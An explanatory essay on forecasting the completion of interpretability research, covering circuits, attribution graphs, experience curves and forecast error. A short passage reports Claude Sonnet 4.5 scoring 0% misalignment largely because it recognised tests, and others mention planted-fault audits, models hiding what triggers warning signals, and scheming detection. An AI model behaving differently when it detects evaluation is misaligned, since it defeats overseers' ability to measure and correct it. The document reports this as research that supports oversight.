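# Forecasting how long alignment research will take when AI may replace the method

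## Why a change of method upsets a research forecast

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. In practice, most alignment work therefore concerns only behaviour.

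Some alignment tasks, such as circuit-level interpretability, require an enormous amount of skilled labour. Circuit-level interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour by finding the connected parts that produce it, saying what each part does and testing the explanation. Planners want to know when such work will end because they may need the results before much stronger systems appear. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that learning to build superintelligence safely is plausibly a huge amount of difficult work, and that people may need it done very fast. Forecasts of this kind of work usually start from the present pace and assume that today's method will still be in use at the end. That assumption is doubtful because AI may change the method rather than only speed up the current one.

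### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one affects the other. During training, the network learns from examples as a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. When someone enters a text, the network turns it into numbers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights on its connections, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which varies with the input. For example, if the numbers 1 and 0.5 arrive through connections with weights 2 and −3, the activation is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

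Researchers can read all of these numbers but learn very little from them alone, partly because a single neuron often has several unrelated meanings. In *Zoom In*, an early essay on circuits, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations. The researchers therefore used the feature as their basic unit. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. It often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a curve or a wheel. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that join them. In the same network, for example, features for wheels and windows feed a feature for cars.

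Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced a circuit small enough to describe completely. In the programming language Python, a piece of text may open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same one. They trained a small language model on Python code and worked out how it picks the closing mark. In an early layer, a "quote detector" neuron has a positive activation at either kind of mark, and a "quote type classifier" neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Later in the model, an attention head (a component that moves information from one position in the text to another) uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the text. The model then produces a double mark if that value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

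The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) and 9 connections. To test the explanation, the researchers froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, and the model still did the task. When they removed the circuit's nodes instead, performance fell severely.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, taking roughly one researcher-day for each. They had chosen circuits that looked simple, in models they had designed to be readable. Commercial models are much harder to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku through a more readable substitute with 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that the model used features for Texas to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they swapped in features for California,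 it answered "Sacramento". But the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those successes captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If a person could read and label one feature a minute, labelling all 30 million would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 working years, before anyone had looked at how the features connect.

### Time left, work left and the rate of work

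The simplest forecast of completion is a division:

time left = work left / rate of work

Suppose a team has 1,200 circuits left to explain and explains 100 a year. At a constant rate, it needs 12 years. If the rate grows by 20% a year, to 120 circuits in the second year and 144 in the third, the team finishes after 6.7 years. Such growth is common, and one standard way to estimate it is to use experience curves, which relate falling cost to cumulative output.

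A method change, the replacement of one way of doing the task by another, makes the rate jump. Two quantities describe the jump. The switch date is the date from which the new method does most of the work, and the speed-up is the rate after the change divided by the rate before it. Write *T* for the years that the old method would need, *s* for the years until the switch and *k* for the speed-up. If the switch comes before the old method would have finished, then

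time left = *s* + (*T* − *s*) / *k*

| Course of the rate | Years to explain 1,200 circuits |
|---|---|
| Constant at 100 a year | 12 |
| Grows by 20% a year | 6.7 |
| Doubles after year 4 | 8 |
| Rises tenfold after year 4 | 4.8 |
| Rises a hundredfold after year 4 | 4.1 |
| Rises tenfold after year 8 | 8.4 |

Once the speed-up is large, its size has little effect on the finish date. Going from tenfold to a hundredfold saves about nine months, whereas switching methods four years later delays the finish by 3.6 years. Size matters much more when the speed-up is small. If the switch comes after year 4, the remaining work takes another four years at double speed but less than ten months at ten times the speed.

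The table also shows why extrapolation fails here. In every case with a jump, the team explains 100 circuits a year until the switch, just as it does when the rate never changes. A forecaster can detect steady growth in the team's records by the second year, but those records contain no sign of a coming jump, so evidence for one has to come from elsewhere.

The new method may not be able to build on the old results. If the team had to redo its first 400 circuits, the tenfold case would end after 5.2 years instead of 4.8. The formula also omits checking time, the time needed to confirm that finished work is correct and usable. If people can check only 300 explanations a year, the 800 circuits that remain at the switch will take at least another two years and eight months, no matter how quickly a machine explains them.

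### Three effects of AI on a task

AI can speed up the steps of an existing method. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that software already does much of the work of locating a circuit, but explaining one remains largely manual. They built an agent, a language model that plans and runs its own experiments, which guesses what a component does, tests the guess by intervening on the component, and tries again if it was wrong. On 84 small circuits whose workings they already knew, the best versions identified a component's general role 79% of the time and the circuit's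 overall task 83% of the time. Most failures came during validation, from problems such as incomplete test plans or code that did not run. The researcher David Demitri Africa judges that AI is already automating a substantial part of the well-specified technical work in alignment. This kind of help speeds up research without changing the method, so an ordinary extrapolation can account for it as long as the gains come gradually.

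AI can also replace the method. The work of Gao and colleagues is an example of a method change, made in this case by people. They trained new models instead of untangling a finished one. As few as one weight in a thousand in the new models is nonzero, so there was much less to untangle. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of comparable performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes this further and finds that a large fraction of the weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

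*Prospects for alignment automation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how AI might invent a method of this sort itself. One AI agent devises ways to analyse a model and earns a reward when its analysis helps a second agent do new tasks better or with less computation. The reward does not favour circuits, so the post says the winning methods "may or may not resemble" current ones. Mathematics has already had a replacement on this scale. An Anthropic model finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, while a human project with five years of funding, described in Xena's *FLT* (2026), was still under way.

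Finally, a change of method can change which results people want. Hardly anyone wants a catalogue of circuits for its own sake. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* says it is unclear how far new techniques for studying a model's internal mechanisms compete with simpler ones. It names learning whether they offer practical advantages as the main goal of safety work in this area. If AI makes it easy to find dangerous behaviour by testing a model from the outside, demand for circuits may shrink. *Prospects for alignment automation* puts a 15% chance on an outcome in which methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs do best on every measure in the scheme.

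This effect changes the amount of work left, not the rate. If users turn out to need only 300 of the 1,200 circuits, the team finishes in three years at the same rate. The work left can also grow. Once explanations are easy to produce, people may ask for every circuit in every new model, and the work left may grow as fast as the rate.

### Two opposite errors

If a task would take 12 years with the present method, but a new method makes the work ten times faster after year 4, the task will take 4.8 years. A forecaster who assumes that the present method lasts will still predict 12. Planners who rely on that forecast may abandon a feasible task as hopeless, or hire and train people for a skill that will be useful for only four more years.

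The opposite error is to assume that a better method will arrive on time. Suppose people need the explanations within six years, and the team, counting on the tenfold speed-up after year 4, stops working by hand and waits. If the switch comes on schedule, the team finishes after 5.2 years, less than five months later than if it had worked by hand until the switch. If the switch slips to year 8, the team has no new explanations at the deadline, when it would have had 600 by continuing by hand. Whether those 600 would be worth the labour depends a great deal on which circuits the team chose to do first.

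Published dates for automation do not justify planning around a single year. *Prospects for alignment automation* gives a 66% interval of 2027 to 2030 for AI to automate interpretability research, which leaves about one chance in three that the date falls outside that range. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives late 2032 as its median date for the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development. The two forecasts do not contradict each other, because the first covers a single specialty and the second covers nearly the whole field. Still, a planner who used the second date for interpretability would expect the change of method at least two years later than one who relied on the first interval.

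A new method may also exist for years before researchers use it for most of their work. Gao and colleagues published theirs in November 2025, but they say their models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and had only preliminary results from applying the approach to ordinary models. The invention of this method therefore did not determine when research on frontier models would switch to it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is likewise more hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods than about conceptual work, but still treats failure as plausible.

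The formula suggests an order of work. A forecaster first defines the finished task, since "work left" cannot be calculated until then, and extrapolates the present method to find how long it would take. The forecaster next finds which stages of the task AI already does, then estimates the switch date. Nobody can measure the speed-up of a method that is not yet in use, so the forecaster has to estimate its likely size from the histories of other tasks: DNA sequencing, the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the mapping of brain wiring. The forecaster then combines these estimates into a range of completion dates, decides which work people should do by hand in the meantime, and revises the range as evidence comes in.

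## Defining what counts as finished

The task "interpret a frontier model" has no completion date until someone replaces it with a task that a team can finish. The team in the earlier examples had 1,200 circuits to explain, but nobody knows how many circuits a frontier model contains. Researchers also disagree about which parts to count and have no agreed test for when the work is done. Four definitions cover most of what people mean by interpreting a frontier model.

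| Finished means | Unit of work | Is the total known? | Who could judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one behaviour on one prompt | One prompt, traced and tested | Yes: one | Anyone with access to the model's internals who repeats the test |
| Explaining a fixed list of behaviours | One behaviour, tested on many prompts | Yes, once someone fixes the list | Whoever set the list, if they also set the test |
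| Accounting for a stated share of the model's computation | One percentage point | 100% by definition, but the percentage depends on the measure | A computer for the score, people for the labels |
| Detecting a stated class of problems reliably | One kind of problem, with a measured detection rate | Only for problems that someone can list or plant | Outsiders who plant problems and keep the answers secret |

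### Tracing one prompt

The best-documented way to explain how a commercial model responds to a single prompt is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between the prompt and one piece of the model's output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes the method, which Anthropic published together with the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers begin by training a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the substitute for reproducing the original's output and penalises it for using many features at once. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 of the 30 million features were active on each token (a word or piece of a word). In a small test model, however, the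 substitute chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of prompts that left out the easiest cases.

For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore correct the substitute so that its output matches the original model's exactly. Wherever the activations of the two differ, they add an uninterpretable "error node" that holds the difference. They also copy the original's attention pattern, which determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point, and hold it fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input.

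Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%. A researcher then reads samples of text that activate each remaining feature, gives it a label, and groups features that do the same job.

The graph describes the substitute, so the last step is to test it on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened too, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened but the "Texas" features hardly changed. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model no longer answered with a capital.

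When the method worked, a trained researcher could usually see the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing could take longer. Anthropic puts the total at a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words. Since only about a quarter of prompts gave useful insight, each explained prompt takes four to eight hours on average before any testing, if failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

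Some of the failures are systematic. The researchers hold the attention pattern fixed, so a graph cannot show why the model draws on one word and not another. When asked in a multiple-choice question which year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks text following a "B", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

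Anthropic released the tools to the public in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). By August, users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs, according to a joint report by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Several groups had rebuilt the method on small open models and reproduced many of the original findings, though error nodes often kept them from tracing the important circuits. In July, Anthropic published a way to add attention to the graphs. This was one of more than a dozen later papers and updates listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Software now also does some of the labelling and grouping.

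### From one prompt to a list of behaviours

The joint report calls attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Explaining a behaviour means finding what many such traces have in common.

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition, where they could check every case. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, they found that one group of features estimates the rough size of the answer while another computes the last digit, 5. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

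Even for addition, they made many mistakes when they labelled features from samples of ordinary text. For instance, they labelled one feature as any sum ending in 5, when it represented only a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The full table of sums exposed the error. Most behaviours that matter for safety, such as refusing a harmful request, have no full table of inputs, so similar mistakes could easily go unnoticed.

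A list of behaviours at least allows a forecast. Suppose it has 200 entries and each needs 20 explained prompts. At four to eight hours a prompt, the work would take 16,000 to 32,000 hours, or roughly 9 to 18 working years, so ten people could do it in one to two years, plus testing. This holds only if the method works on every behaviour in the list. If 40 of them depend on attention in ways the graphs don't show, the team will explain 160 and then stop making progress, however many people it hires. The list is also useful to a forecaster only if someone fixes it, along with the test, before the work starts. If researchers draw it up afterwards from the behaviours they managed to explain, the work will count as finished however few those are.

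### A share of the computation

A model could score 100% while much of it remained unexplained, even though a percentage looks like the most objective definition of finished. Ameisen and colleagues offer two ways to calculate such a percentage. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from identified parts instead of error nodes. Their replacement score is stricter and counts only complete paths from the prompt to the output. One of their example graphs scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Neither score depends on whether anyone has understood the features, and neither covers how the attention pattern forms.

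Later gains in completeness also take many more nodes than early ones. For one prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, a graph with 27 nodes had a completeness score of 0.58, and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70. Raising the score from 0.83 to 0.87 took another 99 nodes. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early gains would predict a finish date that is too early.

For a whole model, the total number of features is a guess. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Labeling a billion features at one a minute would take one person more than 9,000 working years.

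The unit could also change. *Circuit Tracing* uses transcoder features because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) returns to neurons, finds compact circuits, and gets results similar to those of Lindsey and colleagues on one of their case studies. A team that switched units halfway through could not carry over its old percentage.

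### Detecting a class of problems

Anthropic's best-known target takes the fourth form. In his 2025 essay, Amodei says the company's goal is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Gülen (2025) reported this goal under the title *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, which suggests something much larger. Amodei separately expects interpretability to become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He compares this to a brain scan that would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power.

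The 2027 goal has a date, but Amodei does not say which problems count, what share of them is "most", or how often a method must succeed to be reliable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a safety goal that is easier to judge. In February 2026 the company committed to building, by 1 January 2027, a method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that would at least match all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. It also promised a report comparing the two sets of findings. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic was judging its own work, but it had said in advance what it would measure.

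Interpretability could have a similar test. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers can estimate a detection rate by planting many faults. If a method finds 30 out of 30, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 10% of such faults. To lower that limit to about 1%, the method would have to find 300 out of 300. The result would apply only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

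Finding nothing in a real model is even weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so a clean result should only slightly lower our estimate of the danger. Developers still have to make a judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It lists as a limitation that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than the company expects.

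Outsiders have trouble checking such a judgement. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about his company's safety documents: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Models that change before the analysis ends

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues published their partial account of it five months later. A fuller analysis could easily take longer than the model stays in use. Suppose explaining a model from scratch takes 18 months and developers replace their models every 6 months. A team that stays with the model it started on will finish just as the third successor comes out.

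The team could instead move to each new model as it appears. In six months it explains a third of a model, and it keeps whatever earlier results still hold. If a share *c* of the results carries over from each model to the next, the share explained by the time a model is replaced approaches

(1/3) / (1 − *c*)

| Share of results that carries over | Most of a current model that the team explains |
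|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Half | 67% |
| Two-thirds | Approaches 100% without reaching it |
| Four-fifths | 100%, first reached after 28 months |

The team can finish only if more than two-thirds of its results carry over from one model to the next. In general, the share has to exceed 1 − (time between models / time per analysis). Even if four-fifths carries over, the team has to redo a fifth of the work for each new model, which takes 3.6 of the 6 months before the next one. A faster method lowers the required share. If the work went ten times faster, a full analysis would take 1.8 months, and the team could finish each model with more than four months to spare even if nothing carried over.

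Some evidence suggests that circuits do carry over. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training and found them consistent over time and between models of different sizes. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers have found very similar circuits for the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from another company.

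That is encouraging, but the Dallas question is simple, and two models may well share the obvious route from city to state to capital without sharing much else. Features do not transfer between models, so researchers have to train a new transcoder for each one and label its features before they can check whether a known circuit is there. Knowing the circuit from an earlier model gives them a good guess about what to look for, which saves some of the work but probably not two-thirds of it.

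### The dispute over the goal

Researchers also disagree about whether to aim for complete understanding. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped for it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises Nanda's later view as that the most ambitious vision of interpretability "is probably dead". Nanda still thinks a moderately reliable way to find deceptive AI would be extremely helpful as one safeguard among several.

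Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, explains why the team changed its approach. Its members were disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own, and saw no sign that the errors left by feature-finding methods were going away. They now choose concrete tasks that stand in for a safety goal and try the simplest method first.

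The main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers corrected a misleading safety test with very little understanding of how the model worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

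In the post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal. He argues that a real explanation can separate hypotheses that look the same from the outside, such as whether or not a model is scheming. He also argues that it is more likely to apply to future systems, which may differ greatly from current ones. This matters for the moving target because general knowledge about networks carries over. A commenter adds that practical methods may have a limit, because training a model against a warning signal gives it an incentive to hide whatever sets the signal off.

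Another commenter thinks full understanding is unattainable, because being certain of even one answer about a model requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Gao concedes that the goal might be impossible and that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, but thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it. By Gao's account, however, the strictest available measures give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so forecasters have no rate of progress to extrapolate from them. Forecasters could extrapolate from weaker measures, but they would then be forecasting progress towards a weaker goal.

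Both sides have good arguments, and neither settles which kind of work will pay off, but researchers have been moving towards practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which used to aim mainly to understand models fully, has shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Anyone forecasting a date for full reverse engineering therefore cannot assume that the teams behind past results will keep working on it at the same rate.

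## Extrapolating the present method with experience curves

Once a team has fixed its list of circuits, the time left depends on how many hours people put in and how many hours each circuit takes. Hours per circuit tend to fall as people gain practice and write better tools, and an experience curve estimates how fast they fall. The resulting baseline is the date the work would end if the present method were used throughout.

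### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Paul Wright showed that the cost of building a given aeroplane fell by a constant fraction each time the number built doubled. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, write Wright's law as a straight line between two logarithms:

*y* = *y*₀ + *ωx*

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost of one unit, *x* is the natural logarithm of cumulative output, and *y*₀ is the value of *y* for the first unit. The slope *ω* is negative when costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2 to the power *ω*, so with *ω* = −0.32 the cost falls by about 20% per doubling.

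Early studies suggested that costs generally fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, but Lafond and colleagues think this figure almost surely came from a biased sample. In their own data, costs fall per doubling by about 5% for wind turbines, 23% for solar panels and 44% for transistors. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the rate for the task at hand.

In an invented example, a team has explained 75 circuits, the latest of which took 40 hours, and the time per circuit falls by 20% each time the total number explained doubles. The team wants to reach 1,200 circuits, which is four doublings away.

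| Circuits explained so far | Hours for the next circuit |
|---|---|
| 75 | 40 |
| 150 | 32 |
| 300 | 25.6 |
| 600 | 20.5 |
| 1,200 | 16.4 |

The remaining 1,125 circuits would take about 24,600 hours, compared with 45,000 if every circuit took 40 hours. Two people each working 1,800 hours a year would finish in just under 7 years instead of 12.5. Most of the improvement comes early, since the first 20% fall in hours per circuit takes 75 circuits and the fourth takes 600.

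### The time trend

The time trend, or generalised Moore's law, uses the calendar instead of output:

*y* = *y*₀ + *μt*

Here *t* is the number of years since the start and *μ* is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost. The name comes from Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a steady pace.

The two laws look like rival theories, but they give the same forecast whenever cumulative output grows exponentially. Suppose *x* rises by the same amount *r* every year, so that *x* = *x*₀ + *rt*. Putting this into Wright's law gives

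*y* = (*y*₀ + *ωx*₀) + *ωrt*

This is a time trend with *μ* = *ωr*. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimated *ω* at −0.380 and *r* at 0.318, which multiply to −0.121. When they measured *μ* directly from the prices, they also got −0.121, which means prices fell about 11% a year.

Wright's law and a time trend give different forecasts when output stops growing exponentially. If the invented team explains a steady 75 circuits a year, the first doubling of its total takes one year, the second two and the fourth eight. It reaches 1,200 circuits after 15 years, when Wright's law predicts 16 hours per circuit. A forecaster who saw the 20% fall in the first year and extended it as a time trend would predict 1.4 hours. Research teams often have flat budgets, so this error would be easy to make.

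### Which law forecasts better

Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 products and technologies, mostly chemicals, with some energy technologies, computer hardware, household goods and foods. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and checking the forecasts against what happened. For each product, they fitted both laws to six years of data (five yearly changes) and forecast the following years. Then they moved the window forward a year and repeated this.

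Wright's law was tested with the true figures for future output, an advantage no real forecaster has, but it was still only slightly more accurate than the time trend. The two methods' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The data contain little that could distinguish the laws because cumulative output is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. If production grows by about 10% a year with random ups and downs, the variance of growth in the cumulative total is only about a twentieth of the variance of growth in production. The total then grows at an almost constant rate over time.

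The difference still matters a great deal to someone deciding how many people to hire. A time trend predicts the same cost in 2030 whatever the team does, while Wright's law predicts that a team will reach the lower cost sooner if it doubles its output sooner. That is true only if practice causes the fall in cost, and Lafond and colleagues stress that the evidence establishes only a correlation. The cause could run the other way, since a lower price raises demand. In interpretability, for example, Anthropic released tools that made attribution graphs easy to produce, and users then generated thousands of them.

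Costs can also fall without much output. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee reported in 2015 that some technologies improved significantly while producers were still making very little. In *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology), Funk says his 2015 study covered 13 science-based technologies and that new materials enabled most of their rapid improvements. Interpretability resembles these cases more than aircraft assembly, because some of its largest gains, such as the move from neurons to features, came from new ideas rather than from repeating an old procedure. Wright's law describes practice within one method reasonably well, but it gives weak grounds for expecting a larger team to reduce costs faster.

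### How wrong the forecast is likely to be

A predicted cost is of little use without a range. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a range for forecasts based on the time trend and tested it on 53 technologies. They assume that the logarithm of cost changes each year by *μ* plus a random shock. The shocks are independent, average zero and have standard deviation *K* (unrelated to the speed-up *k*). Each shock is permanent, so if a bad year leaves the cost 10% higher than expected, later years start from that higher level.

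Nobody knows the true *μ*, so the forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes and projects that average *τ* years ahead. The forecast error is then

error = *τ* × (true *μ* − estimated *μ*) + sum of the next *τ* shocks

Each future shock has variance *K*², so *τ* of them together have variance *K*²*τ*. The estimate of *μ* is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. Multiplying the estimate by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*², which gives *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the variances add:

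variance of the error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from events that have not happened yet, so more past data cannot reduce it. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in estimating the trend. It shrinks with a longer record but grows with the square of the horizon, because a small error in the slope adds up every year. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record.

With *K* = 0.3, *m* = 5 and *τ* = 5, the variance is 0.09 × (5 + 5) = 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.95. Since these are logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of *e*^0.95, or about 2.6, in either direction. If the invented team takes five years over its four doublings, the one-standard-deviation range around the forecast of 16 hours per circuit is about 6 to 42 hours. The team began at 40 hours, so five years without any progress would fall within that range.

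The same calculation for other records and horizons, still with *K* = 0.3, gives these factors:

| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

A short record does almost no harm to a forecast for next year and ruins one for the next decade.

A *K* of 0.3 is high for an ordinary product but not for a fast-improving one. Farmer and Lafond estimate *K* at 0.15 for solar panels, 0.24 for transistors and 0.32 for hard disks, and at 0.1 or less for most chemicals. Lafond and colleagues show that the formula also holds for Wright's law if cumulative output grows at a constant rate and the forecaster knows that rate.

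### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond could make 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, again from windows of five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts. The data include several clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes in their main test, as one would expect if each technology's underlying rate of progress stays roughly constant.

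The size of the errors was less reassuring. A forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same short record, and with only five changes in the record, this doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated *K*. The actual squared errors were about twice as large again, which Farmer and Lafond attribute to good and bad years coming in runs. Together, these corrections quadruple the variance in the worked example, raising the typical (root mean square) error from a factor of 2.6 to nearly 7.

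Selection also makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster can't know in advance which group a new technology will join. About one in five were dropped, so the forecaster should give some weight to the possibility that hours per circuit will hardly fall at all. Even the technologies that did improve tended to progress a little more slowly than forecast beyond about 11 years.

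### Why circuits are harder to forecast than solar panels

Interpretability has hardly any cost data. Gao and colleagues needed roughly one researcher-day for each circuit, and Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours for each prompt. These are single figures for different kinds of work, not a yearly series. If someone began a series today, the first four annual figures would give only three changes. When *K* is estimated from those same three changes, the formula's expected squared error is infinite.

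A forecaster can get round this by estimating *K* from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster are also less predictable, and that *K* is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. For the invented team, whose cost falls by about 16% a year, this gives a *K* of 0.16. That should probably be treated as a minimum, because the fit comes mostly from established industrial products, and a young research method with few practitioners is likely to be more erratic.

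Alignment research also has no standard unit, which Farmer and Lafond call a ubiquitous problem in technology forecasting. Electricity is a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is always the same amount of energy, though making generation cleaner and safer has added to the cost. Television sets are harder to compare over time because a modern set is a much better product than an early one.

Circuits, like television sets, are not a uniform product. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes, while a graph for one prompt in a commercial model can have many more. If a team does the easy circuits first, its hours per circuit may rise even as its skill improves. If it moves to models designed to be readable, its hours will fall even though nobody has become better at explaining ordinary models. To help separate skill from difficulty, the forecaster could keep a fixed test set of twenty circuits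 and record each year how long people who had never seen them took to explain them.

### Tracking a method or tracking a function

The forecaster's main decision is whether the cost series should follow a method, such as the hours needed to trace one attribution graph, or a function, such as the cost of finding a planted fault at a stated detection rate using whatever technique works best at the time.

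Basnet and Magee (2016) point out in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* that Wright studied the manufacture of one fixed aircraft design, while Moore compared a succession of newly designed chips. A curve for a fixed design measures how well people learn to repeat it, while a curve across designs also includes the gains from replacing one design with the next.

The difference can be very large. Suppose, in another invented case, that the cost of any one method falls by 10% a year, and that twice in 12 years a new method cuts the cost of the work to a fifth. Someone who tracks a single method will see costs fall by 10% a year, while someone who tracks the function will see them fall by an average of 31% a year.

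Both figures are correct. The 10% trend includes no change of method, so the forecaster has to add one separately. The 31% trend already includes two, so adding another jump of the usual size would count the same improvement twice, unless there is reason to expect changes of method to become larger or more frequent.

Forecasts from the function series are also much less certain. In the invented case, each method improves perfectly smoothly, but the two jumps give the function series a *K* of about 0.63. From 12 yearly changes, a forecast five years ahead would have a standard deviation of about a factor of 5. In real data, the largest *K* Farmer and Lafond report is 0.83, for DNA sequencing, whose cost series also spans a change of method.

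A function series is preferable if it is long enough to include several changes of method, because it measures what users want and requires no guess about the next invention. Interpretability has no such series, so for now it is more practical to track the present method, accept that the result is only a baseline, and estimate the change of method from other evidence. The forecaster should at least keep data from different techniques separate. If a team adopts a new technique in its fourth year, a line drawn through all six years of its data describes neither technique.

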